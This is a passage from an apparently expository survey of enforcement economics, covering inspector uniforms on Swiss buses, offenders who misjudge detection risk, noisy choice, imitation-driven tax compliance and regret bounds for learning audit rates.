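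Because PostAuto did not assign the uniforms at random, the researchers used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that compares inspections under similar conditions, and controlled for 71 characteristics of the lines. Uniformed inspectors checked about as many passengers per hour as their colleagues in plain clothes but caught 0.156 fewer evaders per hour, about 26 per cent of the average of 0.6. This suggests that some passengers saw the uniform and bought a ticket or got off. The comparison can't rule out differences in the inspectors' ability or in local events that the records don't contain.

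This supports the idea that people respond to detection alone, but not quite in the way the models assume. Drivers in the car-park example respond only to the probability of inspection, while the bus passengers reacted to an inspector they could see. There is a hint that passengers may also react to the usual inspection rate, which would be closer to the theory. On some lines with many inspection hours in the previous month, the best rule for catching evaders was to use uniforms, perhaps because passengers there already expected a check. But a direct test found no relation between the previous month's hours and the effect of a uniform (*p* = 0.78).

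Whether inspectors should wear uniforms or plain clothes also depends on the operator's objective. Inspectors in plain clothes bring in an estimated 14 to 16 Swiss francs more in fines per hour. An operator that wants compliance might still prefer uniforms, since they may also discourage evasion on later trips, an effect the study does not measure.

### People who misjudge the risk

Surveys suggest that many people have only a vague idea of the chance of getting caught. *Optimal law enforcement with sophisticated and naïve offenders* (Buechel, Feess and Muehlheusser, 2020) cites one in which respondents put the arrest rate for burglary at 38 per cent, when it was 14, and the rate for murder at 52 per cent, when it was 90. In the paper's own model, sophisticated offenders know the true probability of detection *p*, while naïve ones assume a fixed probability *p̂* unless the authority publishes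 the true one. With a fine *k*, a sophisticated person violates if the gain exceeds *pk*, and a naïve one if it exceeds *p̂k*.

The authority decides how much to inspect and whether to publish the rate. Suppose there are 100 drivers, the patrol only writes tickets, and the drivers' gains from breaking the rule are spread evenly between zero and the fine. The share of drivers deterred then equals the inspection rate they expect. Each driver deterred is worth 1, and inspecting at rate *p* costs 100*p*². If the authority publishes the rate, its best choice is 50 per cent, which deters 50 drivers at a cost of 25, for a net benefit of 25.

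Now suppose 60 of the drivers are naïve and believe the inspection rate is 40 per cent. If the authority keeps quiet, only the other 40, the sophisticated drivers, react to the actual rate, and the authority's best rate is 20 per cent. That deters 8 sophisticated and 24 naïve drivers at a cost of 4, so the net benefit is 28. With only 20 naïve drivers, silence would yield a net benefit of 24, which is less than publishing the rate would yield. In general, an authority does best either to inspect a lot and announce it, or to inspect little and let people overestimate the risk. The announcements that Buechel and colleagues collected fit this pattern. In one of them, Frankfurt's transport authority reported a 52 per cent increase in ticket inspectors.

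Overestimates can also last longer than underestimates. Buechel and colleagues cite a 2018 model by D'Antoni in which people who think the risk is low break the rule and learn the truth, while people who think it is high comply and never find out.

Misperception is another reason to set the fine below the maximum. An authority that faces many naïve people would like to combine rare inspections with a high fine. But a fine that is too high also deters naïve people whose gain exceeds the harm, because they don't know how rarely anyone inspects.

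At car park B, where 80 drivers gain 20 and the fine is 20, the true threshold is 0.5. Suppose 60 of these drivers believe that the inspection rate is 0.3 and violate whatever the regulator does. The other 20 still switch to compliance at 0.5, so the jump in prevented harm shrinks from 40 units to 10. The revenue problem changes more. Revenue from fines rises to 800 a day at a rate of 0.5, drops to 600 when the informed drivers start to comply, and then rises again, passing 800 at a rate of two thirds. The revenue problem was a linear program because exceeding a threshold never increased revenue. Here it can, at least until the misinformed drivers are fined so often that they revise their belief about the inspection rate.

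If the misinformed drivers overestimate the risk instead, they comply without the regulator spending anything, and the revenue problem is still a linear program, but with fewer violators. If nobody knows the true rate, inspection doesn't affect anyone's decision. The shares of violators are then fixed, so the revenue and harm problems are both linear programs.

### Noisy choice at car park B

People also make mistakes even when they know the risk. Under the *logit rule*, or quantal response, they are more likely to choose better options but don't always do so. *Responding to Promises* uses this rule for followers in a repeated game. The probability that a follower chooses an action is proportional to e raised to *η* times the action's average payoff, so a large *η* means few mistakes.

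At inspection rate *b*, violating at B brings a driver 20 − 40*b* on average and complying brings zero. The share of drivers who violate is therefore

*v* = 1/(1 + e^(*η*(40*b* − 20))).

With *η* = 0.2, an advantage of 5 a day makes the better choice about 2.7 times as likely as the other. The table compares this with exact best response.

| Inspection rate at B | Violators, exact | Violators, noisy | Harm prevented, exact | Harm prevented, noisy | Fines, exact | Fines, noisy |
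|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80 | 73 | 16 | 21 | 320 | 293 |
| 0.4 | 80 | 55 | 32 | 47 | 640 | 442 |
| 0.5 | 80 or 0 | 40 | 40 or 80 | 60 | 800 or 0 | 400 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 25 | 80 | 70 | 0 | 298 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 7 | 80 | 79 | 0 | 106 |

The share of violators now falls gradually as inspection increases, by at most two percentage points for each additional point of inspection. Ties no longer matter, because half of the indifferent drivers violate and half comply. The most the regulator can collect at B drops from 800 to about 442, and the inspection rate that collects it is near 0.4 instead of 0.5.

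Neither objective is linear any more, because both contain the inspection rate multiplied by a curved function of that rate. The best plan can also change. If drivers at all three car parks make mistakes with *η* = 0.2, inspecting B and C half the time each prevents about 113 units of harm instead of 150. Inspecting A about 62 per cent of the time and B about 38 per cent prevents about 128.

A solver that starts from the old plan and makes only small changes would not find the new one, because a little inspection at A prevents less harm than the same time at B or C. The advantage of A appears only near its threshold, so smoothing the response doesn't by itself make the harm problem easy. With very few mistakes, the response is almost a jump, and the regulator again has to choose which sites to cover.

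### When compliance pays for enforcement

People may also copy others instead of calculating their own best choice. Earlier models of imitation produced cycles of crime and inspection. Meacci, Muñoz and Nuño (2026), in *Analytical modelling of compliance dynamics under fiscal feedback*, add a budget, so that taxes from those who pay fund the search for those who don't. Each person occasionally compares outcomes with someone chosen at random. If that person behaves differently and does better, the first switches to the other's behaviour with a probability proportional to the advantage.

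Let *c* be the share of people who pay, and measure money in years of tax. If everybody paid, the authorities would detect a cheater at rate *D* per year. At lower compliance they can afford only *Dc*. Each detection costs the cheater a sanction *F* and makes him pay again. Without education campaigns or spontaneous new cheating, the number of cheaters grows at the yearly rate

*λc*(1 − *FDc*) − *μ* − *Dc*.

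The bracketed term is the tax saved minus the expected sanction, *λ* is the speed of imitation, and *μ* is the rate at which cheaters stop on their own. Meacci and colleagues take *λ* = 0.1 and *μ* = 0.01 from an earlier model, not from data.

If the sanction is 30 years of tax and the authorities get 3 per cent of the common budget, *D* is about 0.029. The growth rate of cheating is then negative when everyone pays, so cheating dies out, but slightly positive when half the people pay. The tipping point is about 37 per cent cheaters. Society returns to full compliance after a shock that keeps the share of cheaters below that point, but after a larger shock the share rises to about 82 per cent and stays there.

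In this case, people who imitate others comply even though cheating is profitable. When everyone complies, the expected sanction for cheating is only 0.87 years of tax, so people who calculated the expected gain would all cheat. Imitators keep complying because a rare cheater stops or gets caught before many others copy him.

There are thus two budgets instead of one sharp threshold, one that maintains compliance and a higher one that restores it after it has collapsed.

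| Sanction, in years of tax | Budget share to keep compliance | Budget share to restore it | Cheaters after a collapse at the lower budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1% | 8.2% | 33% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 5.7% | 78% |
| 30 | 2.3% | 3.6% | 85% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 1.8% | 88% |

A harsher sanction makes both tasks cheaper, as Becker's argument suggests, but it widens the relative gap between their costs. There is no tipping point with sanctions up to 1.25 years of tax. Above that, recovery can also be extremely slow. With a sanction of 30 years of tax and a budget 10 per cent above the rescue level, halving the number of cheaters takes about 120 years.

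If a regulator starts from full compliance and has a fixed sanction, the condition is still a lower limit on spending, which fits into a linear program. The limit is higher after compliance collapses, so the same policy can lead to two different outcomes. An ordinary bilevel program can't represent this because its lower level depends on the policy and not on the past.

The tipping point disappears if the authorities receive a fixed amount of money instead of a share of revenue, so a city worried about collapse could fund inspections this way. The model leaves collected fines out of the budget. An agency that keeps its fines would have some income even when many people cheat, which should weaken the feedback.

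### Learning by auditing

A regulator that doesn't know people's gains can try different inspection rates and see what happens. The usual measure of what this costs is *regret*, the difference between what the best fixed policy would have earned and what the regulator actually earned while learning. If *V*(*p*) is the average payoff from policy *p*, the regret after *T* rounds is

*T* × (the largest *V*(*p*)) − [*V*(*p*₁) + *V*(*p*₂) + … + *V*(*p*_T)].

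If the best plan prevents 150 units of harm a day and the regulator averages 140 over 100 days, its regret is 1,000 units. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, *T*, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, the auditor knows the payments and penalties but not how many people belong to each type, and the mix can change every round. After each round it learns only its own total payoff. The regret is at most a constant times

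*n*√(*Tm*² log *m*),

for *n* people and *m* types. With a fixed number of types, it grows like the square root of *T*, even though the auditor's payoff jumps when people switch from lying to honesty.

The jumps cause little trouble because the auditor can calculate where they are. Roughly *m*² policies are worth considering, and this list never changes because it depends on payments and penalties, not on the mix of people. The algorithm scores each policy and picks one at random, favoring higher scores. It then updates the scores, making a larger correction for a bad result from a policy it rarely tries. Each policy has to stay a small distance from a threshold, but the algorithm halves this distance every round, so the total loss from these margins stays small.

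In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, the auditor has less information. It is a firm that doesn't know how much applicants gain from faking. Each round, the firm sets its audit rates, one new applicant arrives, and the firm sees only its own payoff. It never learns what an honest applicant would have done under fewer audits. How fast the firm learns then depends on how the thresholds are spread.

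If people's thresholds are spread smoothly, with fewer people at higher thresholds, and each person would fake only one feature, the firm's payoff from auditing that feature has a single peak as the audit rate varies. By trying two nearby rates enough times, the firm can learn which side the peak is on and ignore the other side. The payoff curve is nearly flat close to the peak, so small errors in the rate reduce the payoff only slightly. If the firm sees its payoff for each feature separately, regret grows like √*T*, apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can do better in general.

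### Why abrupt thresholds slow learning

When many people share the same threshold, the regulator's payoff follows a sawtooth pattern as the audit rate rises. Suppose there are *N* groups of equal size, with thresholds 1/*N*, 2/*N* and so on up to 1. Each person deterred is worth 1, and auditing at rate *p* costs *p*. At each threshold, the value of deterrence equals the cost of auditing, so the payoff is zero. Between thresholds, the payoff is negative because extra audits cost money without deterring anyone else.

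If a small share *ε* of the population moves from one group to the group just below it, the lower group's threshold becomes the best audit rate, with a payoff of *ε*, and all the other thresholds still yield zero. The firm has to find this rate, and it learns nothing about where the rate is from results at other thresholds.

Because each result is partly chance, noticing an advantage of *ε* takes about 1/*ε*² trials at each threshold, or *N*/*ε*² in all. With *T* rounds, the firm can therefore miss an advantage of about √(*N*/*T*). Missing it every round costs *T* times as much, which is √(*NT*). More thresholds make the search harder, but *ε* cannot be larger than a whole group, 1/*N*. Setting √(*N*/*T*) equal to 1/*N* gives *N* = *T*^(1/3), and the regret becomes

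√(*T*^(1/3) × *T*) = *T*^(2/3).

Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, regret of √*T* is 1,000, an average loss of 0.001 per round, while regret of *T*^(2/3) is 10,000, an average loss of 0.01 per round. In this example there are about 100 thresholds. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that no algorithm can avoid regret of order *T*^(2/3) for some populations.

This is consistent with the square-root bound for the auditor with known payments, because that bound holds for a fixed number of types, while the number of thresholds here grows with *T*. Knowing the thresholds wouldn't help the firm much in this example, because there would still be too many to test. With only one unknown threshold per feature, regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of *T*, according to earlier work that Ebrahimi and Franceschetti cite.

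A simple method nearly matches the lower bound for one feature. The firm tries only rates on a grid with steps of *w*. Rounding up to the grid loses at most *w* per round, or *wT* in total, and searching the 1/*w* grid points adds a loss of about √(*T*/*w*). Both losses are *T*^(2/3) when *w* = *T*^(−1/3). With *m* features the grid has far more points, so the guarantee weakens to about *T*^((*m*+1)/(*m*+2)), which is *T*^(3/4) for two features and *T*^(4/5) for three.

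Learning is harder for the regulator when people can fake either of two features, even if their thresholds are spread smoothly. If the two thresholds are independent and evenly spread, the share of people deterred is the product of the two audit rates, so raising one rate deters no one while the other is zero. The payoff therefore no longer has the simple shape that made the search quick.

Noisy choice also removes the jumps. For followers who choose by the logit rule, *Responding to Promises* gives an algorithm whose regret grows like √*T*, though it takes a lot of computation. This bound isn't directly comparable with the audit results, because the leader in that paper knows every follower type's payoffs and learns after each round which type she faced.

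The same paper allows followers to respond to an average of the leader's past policies. If drivers at car park B respond to the average of the last five days, and the regulator raises the rate from 0.4 to 0.7, the average is 0.46 on the first day and 0.52 on the second. Exact responders would start to comply only on the second day, so a regulator that judged the new rate by the first day would wrongly abandon it. For noisy followers who remember *w* rounds, regret grows like √(*wT*), so it is about ten times as large with a memory of a hundred rounds as with a memory of one.

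These bounds do not account for how inspectors work, which affects the number of evaders caught, as the Swiss buses illustrate. An operator that relies on uniformed checks alone will probably underestimate evasion. People who deal with the same regulator for years can also mislead it on purpose by cheating less than they would like while it is learning, and it may then conclude that few audits are enough. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti suggest that the firm delay its use of new observations, so that people gain less later from holding back now.
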